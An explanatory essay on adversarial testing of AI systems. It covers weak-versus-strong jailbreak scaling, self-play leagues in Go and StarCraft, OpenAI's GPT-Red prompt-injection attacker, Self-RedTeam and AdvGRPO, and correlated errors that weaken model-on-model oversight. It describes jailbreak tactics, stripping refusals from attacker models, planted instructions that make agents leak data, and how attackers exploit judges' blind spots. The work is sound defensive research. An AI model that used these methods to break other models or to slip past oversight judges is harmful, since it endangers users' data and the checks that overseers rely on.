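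Such large contradictions were rare. With 400 visits, the program's evaluations, which range from −1 to +1, differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of the tests with rotated or reflected boards, 0.03% of the tests of recommended moves, and 0.01% or less of the other two kinds of test. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of three to seven. Stockfish, which uses a different search method, also failed all four kinds of test in some positions.

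Fluri and colleagues then searched for failures deliberately, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters positions and keeps those that produce the largest contradictions. Against a version of Leela with 1,600 visits, the algorithm found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling. It had no skill at chess beyond what it got from querying Leela, so this is another case in which aiming at a particular target made up for a lack of general strength.

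Consistency checks miss errors that a program repeats in every version of a position. A reflected Go board contains the same rings, so KataGo would probably misjudge both versions in the same way. Checking KataGo's recommended moves might expose the flaw, because its estimate of its winning chances often drops sharply just before the capture. But someone would first have to supply a position containing a ring.

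The same method works on language models. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability of an event and, separately, of its opposite. In 10.9% of the pairs, the two probabilities added up to a total more than 20 percentage points away from 100%. Telling the model to consider both versions of the question cut this to 2.9%. But its answers to reworded questions became slightly less consistent, so, as with KataGo, fixing one kind of error did not fix related ones.

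### When language models attack stronger language models

In Go, a weak attacker can beat a much stronger system, but Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that weak language models rarely broke much stronger ones. They tested more than 600 pairs, using 22 attackers and 29 targets.

The attackers tried to jailbreak the targets, which means getting a model to give harmful help that its developer trained it to refuse. Safety-trained models often refuse to take part in such attacks, so the team first retrained the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals. Each attacker received instructions and examples of human tactics, such as role-play and emotional appeals, then wrote prompts, saw the target's replies and tried again. The team used four versions of this method and 50 harmful requests, and counted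 a request as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

More capable attackers succeeded more: their success, averaged over all targets, rose almost linearly with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker.

To describe this pattern, the team defined the capability gap between an attacker and a target as

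gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

where a and t are the shares of MMLU-Pro questions that the attacker and target answer correctly. The gap is positive when the attacker scores higher. The logarithms give more weight to differences near the top and bottom of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%.

For each target, the team fitted a curve of the form

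success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(k · gap + b))

where k sets how steeply success rises with the gap and b shifts the curve to the left or right. The curve is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. The median values were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. With these values, an attacker that scores the same as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests. If the attacker scores 60% and the target 80%, the predicted rate is 8%. If the scores are the other way round, it is 71%.

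The curve for Qwen2.5, a family of open models, also predicted the results for reasoning models from Google and OpenAI that the team had not used to fit it. These models were all more capable than any of the attackers. The successful predictions are good evidence that the pattern was not limited to small open models.

The evidence on attacker capability is more convincing than the evidence on target capability. Each curve describes a single target, so the target's safety training stayed the same while the attackers changed. Comparisons between targets are harder to interpret because developers may have given the more capable models better safety training. Four early Llama models, for example, were far harder to break than their exam scores predicted, possibly because Meta had trained them to refuse very readily or to resist similar attacks.

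Attackers' success also correlated more strongly with their scores in social sciences than in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that jailbreaking draws on skill at persuasion. This is plausible, since the attacks used persuasive tactics, but the correlation doesn't establish it.

Panfilov and colleagues used their median curve to forecast how well human red-teamers will do as models improve. They assumed that a human attacker matches a model scoring 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, and predicted that human attackers will succeed less often as targets pass that level. The forecast depends heavily on treating an exam score as a measure of human skill at jailbreaking. People can also learn from one attack to the next, and the tested models could not.

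The models in these experiments are now well behind the best ones. More recently, *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that a model trained to attack others succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 did with the same number of queries to the target. It also reports that attackers did better with more computation per attack. These results suggest that training and computation matter as well as general capability, but they don't show that a much weaker model could beat a stronger one.

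### Why a weak attacker succeeded in Go

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if we separate general ability from preparation against a particular target. In Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, each attacker had instructions and up to 25 attempts at a request, and its weights did not change. KataGo's adversary, by contrast, trained against KataGo for about a million games, using a lot of computation, and lost almost all of its early games. General ability probably predicts results fairly well in both settings until an attacker trains against its target.

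Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve may not hold for a weak model trained to attack, because the model's exam score would not reflect its new skill. They also point out that such attackers have often done poorly against newer targets. Similarly, the adversaries in Go won few games against programs they had not trained against.

The adversary in Go also had a perfect signal to learn from, because the rules determine who has won. In jailbreaking, another model usually has to judge whether a reply is harmful, and an attacker trained on those judgements could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of the target's. Imperfect judging probably did not hold back the prompted attackers. When the team gave two of them better judges, those judges picked out the most effective prompt more reliably, but overall success across 25 attempts hardly changed. An attacker in training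 would depend on the judge much more, since every mistaken judgement could affect what it learns.

The attackers also had different tasks. Panfilov and colleagues gave theirs a specific harmful request to pursue and suggested tactics that people had already found. KataGo's adversary started with no information about KataGo's weakness. A curve that predicts success with familiar tactics may not predict which model is best at discovering an unfamiliar kind of failure.

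If a developer can only prompt an outside model, these results favour one that is about as capable as the target or more capable. A weaker model might be enough if the developer can train it against a fixed copy of the target and reliably recognise when an attack succeeds. This training could take a lot of computation, since even a small fraction of the amount used to train a leading language model is large. But KataGo's first successful adversaries had to learn Go from scratch, whereas a language-model attacker could start from an existing model. That might reduce the computation considerably, as it did for the later ring adversaries that started from earlier adversaries.

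## Can a wider form of self-play find these flaws without outsiders?

A developer can build an opponent with a different objective in-house. KataGo's adversary was so similar to KataGo in design and training that KataGo's developers could have built it themselves. They could also have made such opponents a permanent part of training, so that KataGo kept facing new attempts to exploit it.

Wider self-play is the best alternative to outside testing, and both DeepMind and OpenAI have tried it on a large scale. It makes systems harder to exploit than plain self-play does and finds a wider variety of attacks, but it hasn't made outsiders unnecessary. People still beat the resulting StarCraft programs with strategies that training had not prepared the programs for, and the most impressive results for language models come from tests in which the developer also supplied the attacker.

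### Keeping the old opponents

Plain self-play cycles through the same strategies at rock-paper-scissors because each version trains only against the one before it. Policy-space response oracles, a method Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids this by keeping every strategy it has found. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) describes the method as learning an approximate best response to a mixture of policies (strategies). The "oracle" is whatever procedure finds the best response.

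In each round, the method first plays all the strategies in its population against one another. It uses the results to calculate an equilibrium of a smaller game, in which players may choose only from that population. Then it finds a best response to the equilibrium mixture and adds it to the population. If the population starts with a strategy that always chooses rock, the rounds go as follows.

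| Round | Population | Equilibrium mixture | Exploitability of the mixture | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | 1 | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | 0 | Nothing gains |

The first two rounds are the same as in plain self-play. In the third, self-play would answer scissors with rock and begin the cycle again. Policy-space response oracles still has all three strategies, so it can mix them. It then stops because no reply to the mix does better than break even.

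Finding a best response is trivial in this game, but in Go or StarCraft it means training a neural network, which may fail to find the best reply. Suppose the search in round 2 never tries scissors. It finds nothing that beats paper, so the method stops as if it had reached an equilibrium, even though its player always chooses paper and is fully exploitable.

Keeping a population therefore solves the problem of cycles, but not the problem of finding rare flaws. KataGo's adversary was in effect a best response to a population of one. A developer who gave up during the adversary's long stall would have had no reason to add ring attacks to KataGo's training.

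### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Many strategies counter one another, so the game has strong cycles.

According to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, AlphaStar beat the professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each in private matches in December 2018, though TLO was not playing his usual race (one of the game's three factions). DeepMind announced the results in a live broadcast on 24 January 2019, during which MaNa beat a new version. The new version had to move a camera around the map as people do, while the earlier one could see more of it at once.

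Packt Hub quotes DeepMind as saying that the new version of AlphaStar was almost as strong as the old one on its internal leaderboard. DeepMind had trained it against a league of other AlphaStar agents, but had not had time to test it against a professional. Its loss to MaNa shows that a high rating among related programs is weak evidence of how a program will fare against other opponents, though one loss doesn't show that MaNa had found a repeatable weakness.

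Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the league that trained the final version. Every agent started as a network that imitated human players, using 971,000 recorded games. During training, the agents regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league as opponents for the others. There were three kinds of agent:

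- **Main agents** are the ones DeepMind wanted to use. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players from the whole league. The other 15% are against old versions that they can no longer beat and past agents that exploited them.
- **Main exploiters** train only to beat the main agents. If one wins fewer than 20% of its games, it spends some of its time on older versions closer to its own level. Once it wins more than 70% against all the main agents, or runs out of time, a copy joins the league and the exploiter starts again from the network that imitates people.
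- **League exploiters** train to beat everyone in the league. They look for what Vinyals and colleagues call "global blind spots", meaning strategies that no player in the league can beat. They sometimes start again too, with a probability of 25% each time they add a copy.

The exploiters don't have to play well in general, and Vinyals and colleagues expected many of the exploiters' strategies to be easy to beat. This makes them adversaries in the same sense as KataGo's adversaries, except that the main agents keep learning from them.

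For the lesson to stick, main agents have to meet the exploiters often enough. If they chose evenly among all past players, a single dangerous opponent would appear in a tiny share of games. When a main agent plays past players, the league therefore chooses opponent B with a probability proportional to

(1 − w)^p

where w is the main agent's win rate against B, and p is a constant that controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose p = 2 and there are three past players, which the agent beats in 95%, 80% and 40% of games. It will play the first in 0.6% of these games, the second in 10% and the third in 89%.

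Vinyals and colleagues tested the value of the exploiters in a smaller experiment on one map, with one race.

| Agents in the league | Elo rating of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance measures how well one whole league does against another when each chooses its best mixture of players. A higher figure means the league is harder to exploit. The exploiters also made the main agents better players in general. Their rating was 284 points higher than that of main agents trained without exploiters, which corresponds to winning about 84% of games against them.

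In another comparison, an agent trained by plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, and one trained on a mixture of self-play and games against past players reached 1,540. Despite the similar ratings, the plain self-play agent had forgotten more about how to beat its past versions. It won only 46% of games against the past version that gave it the most trouble, compared with 71% for the agent trained on the mixture.

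Exploiters also shaped how AlphaStar played. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* describes a game in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in a wall of buildings. Oriol Vinyals, one of the researchers, credited this habit to the exploiters in particular.

### How people still beat it

The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players, but it wasn't clearly superhuman. It played on anonymous accounts against opponents chosen by the game's matchmaking system, so people had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues note that these matches did not directly measure whether someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

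Some opponents beat AlphaStar without practice. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) found published games in which strong players easily beat it with uncommon strategies. One was the cannon rush, an early attack that uses gun towers built near the opponent's base. AlphaStar was slow to respond because it rarely sent units to find out what its opponent was doing.

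The cannon rush is a well-known human trick, so failing against it is more worrying than failing against an obscure one would be. Nine exploiters had trained for 44 days to find weaknesses like this, and the league had grown to almost 900 players.

Vinyals and colleagues found that the main exploiters did worse as training went on, and took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. Huang and colleagues saw the same decline when they rebuilt AlphaStar, but concluded that the exploiters were losing their ability to find weaknesses. The human wins support Huang and colleagues' explanation, at least in part. As in Go, an attacker may fail only because it is too weak.

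Huang and colleagues responded by giving exploiters opening plans from human games to follow. Some exploiters followed plans with which the main agent often won. Others followed plans that the main agent rarely carried out properly, so that they would explore neglected parts of the game. The team also trained the agents to predict what an opponent was building and rewarded them for scouting.

After ten days of training, the new main agent won at least 44% of its games against every player in both its own league and the rebuilt AlphaStar's. The lowest win rate for AlphaStar's main agent was 1%. The improvement came from changing the opponents' objectives and the agent's training, without using a program from another developer. The scouting changes may account for some of it.

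The team then trained the program for 50 days in total and invited three professionals to play it 20 times each, encouraging them to look for weaknesses. The program led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it. It finished 10–10 against two of them and 12–8 against the third. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that could beat it continually. That is fair, but the professionals were still improving after only a few games, against a program whose training had produced 768 models.

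### Do more opponents make a program harder to exploit?

The StarCraft experiments changed several things at once. Czempin and Gleave ran a simpler test that changed little apart from the number of opponents. They trained one program against a population of opponents, alternately improving the opponents against the program and the program against all of them. The opponents had the same design and objective, and differed only in their random initial weights. The researchers then froze the program and trained new adversaries to beat it.

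One of their games was Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid and score points by hitting each other with a beam of light. An adversary needed fewer than 15 million time steps on average to start beating a program that had learned through plain self-play for 25 million. It needed almost twice as many to start beating a program trained against a population of 80 opponents.

This is a modest gain for so much computation. Every opponent trained for as long as the main program did, so the defender used about 80 times as much computation to roughly double the attacker's work. Adversaries that continued training still beat the defender on average. Adversaries attacking the self-play programs did worse if they trained for too long, apparently because their training was unstable, so by that measure self-play looked more robust than the population. Some self-play programs were also hard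 to attack from the start, while others were easy.

The results were more encouraging in the other game, Simple Push. One player tries to reach a target without knowing which of two landmarks it is, and has to infer this from the other player's movements. Training against two opponents made that player much harder to exploit, and training against 16 worked no better. Czempin and Gleave suggest that this game has only a handful of broad strategies, so a small population can cover them. They don't know how many opponents a more complex game would require. If the number depends on how many broad strategies exist, Go would probably require many, since nine rounds of attack and defence did not cover even the variants of one attack.

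The opponents in Czempin and Gleave's populations also shared the same network design, objective and training method, so even eighty of them may make many of the same discoveries and miss many of the same flaws. The researchers suggest training opponents to be as different from one another as possible, which could achieve the same robustness with fewer of them.

### GPT-Red: a population of language models

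OpenAI applied the idea to language models in *GPT-Red*, published in July 2026. *GPT-Red* focuses on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something a model reads while it works, such as a web page or an email. If the attack succeeds, the model follows them instead of its user's instructions and might, for example, send private data to the attacker.

In each training game, the attacking model receives a goal and one place where it may insert text or an image. It can test drafts on the defending model and revise them before submitting a final attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. The attacker earns a reward if its final attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Both models then learn from the result.

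OpenAI started the attacker from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it against a range of its own models. The training used roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI says this makes it the largest documented training run for safety.

Using many defenders that resist different kinds of attack encouraged the attacker to look for each one's weaknesses. In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, it became better at beating the fixed defender but worse at beating others.

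OpenAI checked this by training an early version against nine frozen defenders. It then took the attacks that had worked on one defender and tried them on the other eight. They did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to individual models. Similarly, in Go, an adversary that could beat one version of KataGo often did badly against another. So a developer can't assume a model is safe because it resists attacks that broke its predecessor.

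The training produced a strong attacker. When OpenAI repeated a public competition in which people had attacked AI models through the material the models read, GPT-Red found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in more scenarios than the human competitors had. In a separate set of ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones but then stalled, while GPT-Red kept making progress. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also manipulated a working vending-machine business in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that another company had built.

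OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. On an internal copy of the public competition, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks worked against the new model. That rate had fallen steadily over successive models, which had trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks in the competition's dataset, apart from one that the automatic grader had wrongly counted as a success.

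The 4% figure is impressive, but it comes from a test against the attacker that helped train the defender. KataGo did similarly well against the adversaries it had trained on, then lost to new ones. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-Red could revise its attacks after trying them on GPT-5.6, whereas KataGo's old adversaries had stopped learning. Even so, the closest equivalent to the Go tests would be to train a new attacker specifically against the finished GPT-5.6, which OpenAI doesn't report doing.

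For its other tests, OpenAI held back the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, some datasets, and all of agentic coding, in which a model uses tools to work on software. On these, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the figures don't describe everyday risk, but they show that the training had not removed the weakness. A later section covers outside tests, which check models trained with GPT-Red without relying on OpenAI's own attacker.

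### Two smaller systems and unfamiliar attacks

Two academic and industrial projects give more detail about how well such training carries over to attacks from elsewhere. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a system in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, the defender replies, and a separate model judges the reply. The defender loses points for giving harmful help or for refusing a harmless request.

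The team proves that at a Nash equilibrium the defender would give a safe reply to every possible prompt. The defender can always guarantee itself a score of at least zero by refusing, since a refusal scores zero. If some prompt gave the defender a negative score, the attacker would do better by switching to that prompt, so the players would not be at equilibrium.

This guarantee depends on reaching an equilibrium, which the team acknowledges is difficult in practice. Also, "safe" here means only that the judge rates the reply as safe. If the judge mistakes a harmful reply for a harmless one, the attacker gets no reward for finding it, and training doesn't push the defender to change.

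As with GPT-Red, an attacker that trained against a fixed defender became repetitive, using a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When the defender learned too, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

The team then tested the defenders with three attack methods it had not used in training. PAIR has a language model revise a single prompt repeatedly, AutoDAN searches for an effective prompt by optimisation, and X-Teaming plans an attack over several turns of conversation. The table gives attack success rates before and after training.

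| Attack method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 29.7% → 14.8% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 21.8% → 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 51.8% → 45.2% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 17.0% → 10.5% |
| X-Teaming | 88% → 62% | 88% → 80% | 76% → 66% |

Every figure improved, so the defenders had learned something more general than how to resist their own attacks. But X-Teaming still succeeded most of the time. It used GPT-4o to plan its attacks, so they came partly from outside the Qwen model family. X-Teaming also attacked over several turns, while Self-RedTeam's games consisted of one prompt and one reply, and GPT-4o was probably more capable than the models it attacked. We can't tell from the results which of these differences mattered.

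In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used separate models for the attacker and defender in a system called AdvGRPO. They first trained attackers from the Qwen family against GPT-4.1. The best attacker, which could converse for up to five turns, succeeded on about 90% of harmful requests. Without further training, it also succeeded on 82% to 93% of requests against models from Microsoft, Meta and Google.

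Attacks often failed to transfer in Go and across GPT-Red's nine defenders, but those tests differed from this one. OpenAI replayed finished attacks on other models, while AdvGRPO's attacker could read each new target's replies and adapt. Its general skill at manipulating language models transferred. The adversary in Go had no comparable ability to adapt. AdvGRPO's targets were also small models that may have been easy to break.

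AdvGRPO's defenders generalised less well than its attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B defender alongside a 14B attacker from the same family. The attack success rate fell from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest, a standard set of harmful prompts, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts in a different style. The attacker came to rely on a narrow set of approaches, and the team thinks this may be why the defender struggled with unfamiliar ones. Two techniques for making a model's word choice less predictable did not make its strategies more varied.

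It is unclear whether AdvGRPO or Self-RedTeam produces the more robust defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues report lower attack success rates for AdvGRPO on all four of their safety tests, but they took the Self-RedTeam figures from a third paper. That paper lists Self-RedTeam's rate on DAN as 36.6%, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 22.2% with the same base model. If the lower figure is right, Self-RedTeam did slightly better than AdvGRPO on DAN, the test that best represents unfamiliar attacks.

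AdvGRPO also shows why the attacker needs to be trained first. If both models start without special training, the defender soon dominates, because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. The defender then gets an excellent training score despite having met few strong attacks. Starting with a trained attacker lowered the average attack success rate on all four tests, although results varied a lot between runs. A larger attacker from the same family also produced a more robust defender, so some of the benefit expected from an outside model could come from using a stronger one.

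### What one lineage can be expected to miss

GPT-Red is descended from GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's own models. The defenders' shared ancestry is not much of a problem in itself, because if every GPT model has the same weakness, an attacker that finds it once can use it against all of them, and training will reward the attack repeatedly. But the attacker has to try the right attack in the first place, and whether it does depends on the model it starts from.

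AlphaStar gives the clearest evidence of how much the starting point matters. An agent that learned without human games reached a rating of only 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. The version that made full use of human games reached 1,540. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent which has learned to fight with ground units will do worse if it starts building aircraft without knowing how to use them. It would need thousands of suitable steps in a row before the new strategy improved its results, so it is very unlikely to discover the strategy by trial and error. The league's variety therefore came largely from people, even though all its opponents were in-house.

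GPT-5.5 gives GPT-Red a much broader starting point than random play, since language models learn from text by a vast number of people. GPT-Red also discovered a type of attack that was new to OpenAI and that outside researchers found independently at around the same time. This suggests that an in-house attacker can find at least some of the attacks that outsiders would. But if GPT-5.5 almost never produces a certain kind of attack, training can't reward it, and more copies of the same attacker would help only a little.

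A shared misjudgement is less of an obstacle when the result doesn't depend on the models' judgement. The rules of Go determined whether KataGo's adversary had won, and some of GPT-Red's tasks have similarly firm answers, such as whether the defender revealed a secret number. For jailbreaks, however, OpenAI scores replies against written criteria for harmfulness. If the model applying those criteria shares a blind spot with the attacker and defender, all three can miss the same failure.

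A developer can reduce this risk by using a judge from another model family and keeping the same attacker. Liu and colleagues switched to a judge from a different family for training and still saw gains when the original judge scored the results. This makes it less likely that their models had merely learned to score well with one judge, though it doesn't rule out mistakes that both judges make.

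The rules of the training game also limit what self-play can find. GPT-Red could usually change only one tool response or a small set of files, and it had less training in long conversations, attacks through images and ordinary jailbreaks. It was not trained to look for failures outside its assigned tasks. Its developers say people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it did not cover. A model from another company would have the same limitation if it were given the same tasks, so this is an argument for letting outsiders choose their own goals and methods.

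Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest two ways to add variety to their own system: including jailbreaks from external sources in the defender's training, and using a more diverse pool of defenders for the attacker. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues nor OpenAI compared a population from one lineage with an equally well-trained population from several, so we can't tell how much an outside attacker would add to a large in-house effort. An outside attacker would add most if models from different families make different mistakes.

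## Do language models from different families make the same mistakes?

Language models from different families often make the same mistakes. When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance, even if different companies made them. Several studies also suggest that the best models share more of their errors than weaker ones do. A model from another family is still usually better at checking a model's work than the model itself, but switching families alone may remove only a small part of the shared errors.

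The relevant measure is error correlation, which is how much more often two models are wrong on the same cases than their error rates alone would predict. If two models each err on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of cases, so each would expose 90% of the other's mistakes. If they always err on the same cases, both are wrong on 10%, and neither would expose any of the other's mistakes.

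### Separately written programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voting system uses the answer that most versions give. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly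 tested reference program.

Six of the students' programs never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one student allowed for only one of these values. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or ordinary testing may catch the unusual mistakes and miss the common ones.

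*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used five agent systems and 23 models, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Of the 69 programs the agents wrote, 48 passed the first 200 tests. These 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

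Most of the failures came from one geometry error. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs, from different agents, instead calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent and 55% of pairs from different agents.

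Combining programs still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three failed 419 times, so voting removed isolated failures much better than shared ones. None of the tested programs written by OpenAI's Codex failed, so any of them would have exposed the circle mistake in another program simply by being correct.

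### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors in language models. It covers the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. For 71 models answering 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with one third by chance.

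The comparison with chance overstates how much the models have in common, because question writers often include a tempting wrong option that two unrelated people might both choose if they didn't know the answer. But this makes little difference to someone who relies on one model to check another, because the checker misses a shared mistake whether it comes from shared training or a tempting option.

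Kim and colleagues then estimated which characteristics of a pair of models were associated with more agreement on wrong answers. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. Even after accounting for these factors, they found that two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more often. On HELM, which includes many of the large companies' own models, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, whereas the same difference in accuracy added about 13.5. These characteristics explain between a third and three-fifths of the variation between pairs.

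Some of the pairs whose mistakes matched most closely came from different developers. One of Google's models and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement linking the two. A developer who used one of these models to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

Shared errors also limit how well a group of models can perform. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The vote fell short partly because weaker models' votes counted as much as stronger models' votes.

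### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

To compare models of different ability, a researcher has to allow for the fact that two accurate models agree often just because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure for this purpose called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

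The observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns to the options. The chance agreement is what two models with the same accuracies would reach if their errors were unrelated:

chance agreement = a₁·a₂ + (1 − a₁)·(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the number of options. If both values are 0.8 and there are five options, the chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/4 = 0.65. An observed agreement of 0.79 gives κ = 0.14/0.35 = 0.4. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree completely. κ counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, unlike a simple count of shared errors.

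Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

More recent models fit the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels. On 400 pairs of responses, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56 (plausible range 0.42 to 0.68), compared with 0.20 for five small open models. Family made little difference among the leading models, with an average correlation of 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of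 Google's Gemini models.

Hossain and colleagues express the effect as a number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0.56, three judges provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones.

But mistakes in the reference labels might account for much of that correlation. Suppose two models err independently on 4% of yes-or-no questions, and 4% of the labels are also wrong. Each model would appear to be about 92% accurate. When a label is wrong, both models would usually be marked wrong, and this alone would produce a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that extra label errors barely changed their result for the small open models, but those models made so many real mistakes that a few bad labels would hardly matter. Label errors are a less convincing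 explanation of the trend that Goel and colleagues found, because that study used benchmarks on which even strong models made plenty of mistakes.

Evidence from programming seems at first to contradict the trend, because stronger models generally had more distinctive failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems and measured how often two solutions failed the same tests, in standard deviations above chance. The average was 2.04. One pair of weaker models scored 2.40, while the pair with the least overlap, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.80.

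The two results may be compatible. Nogueira and colleagues compared each model with all the others, so a strong model's partners were mostly weaker, while Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability. Strong models may make the same mistakes as one another but different mistakes from weak models. Hossain and colleagues also found that leading models shared few errors with small open ones, with a correlation of only 0.07. The results may also differ because a program can go wrong in many ways, while a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers.

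Using different models did help in the programming study. Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much a majority vote among five programs would improve reliability if the programs failed independently. Programs from a mixture of models achieved 44% of that improvement, compared with 24% for programs from a single model. Changing the instructions made almost no difference.

Forecasting errors appear to be even more strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But even good forecasters can have correlated errors, because an error depends on the outcome as well as the prediction. Two excellent forecasters who both gave an event a 30% chance would have identical errors whether or not it occurred. The comparison with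 humans is also only rough, because the human figures come from other research.

### How much does a different family help?

The chance that two models are both wrong depends on how often each errs as well as on the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula:

joint error = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

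Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent, and the second is the additional overlap due to correlation.

The table applies the formula to a model that is wrong 20% of the time, with four possible checkers. The last column shows how many of the model's mistakes each checker would also make and therefore miss.

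| Checker's error rate | Correlation | Both wrong | Share of the model's mistakes that the checker also makes |
|---|---|---|---|
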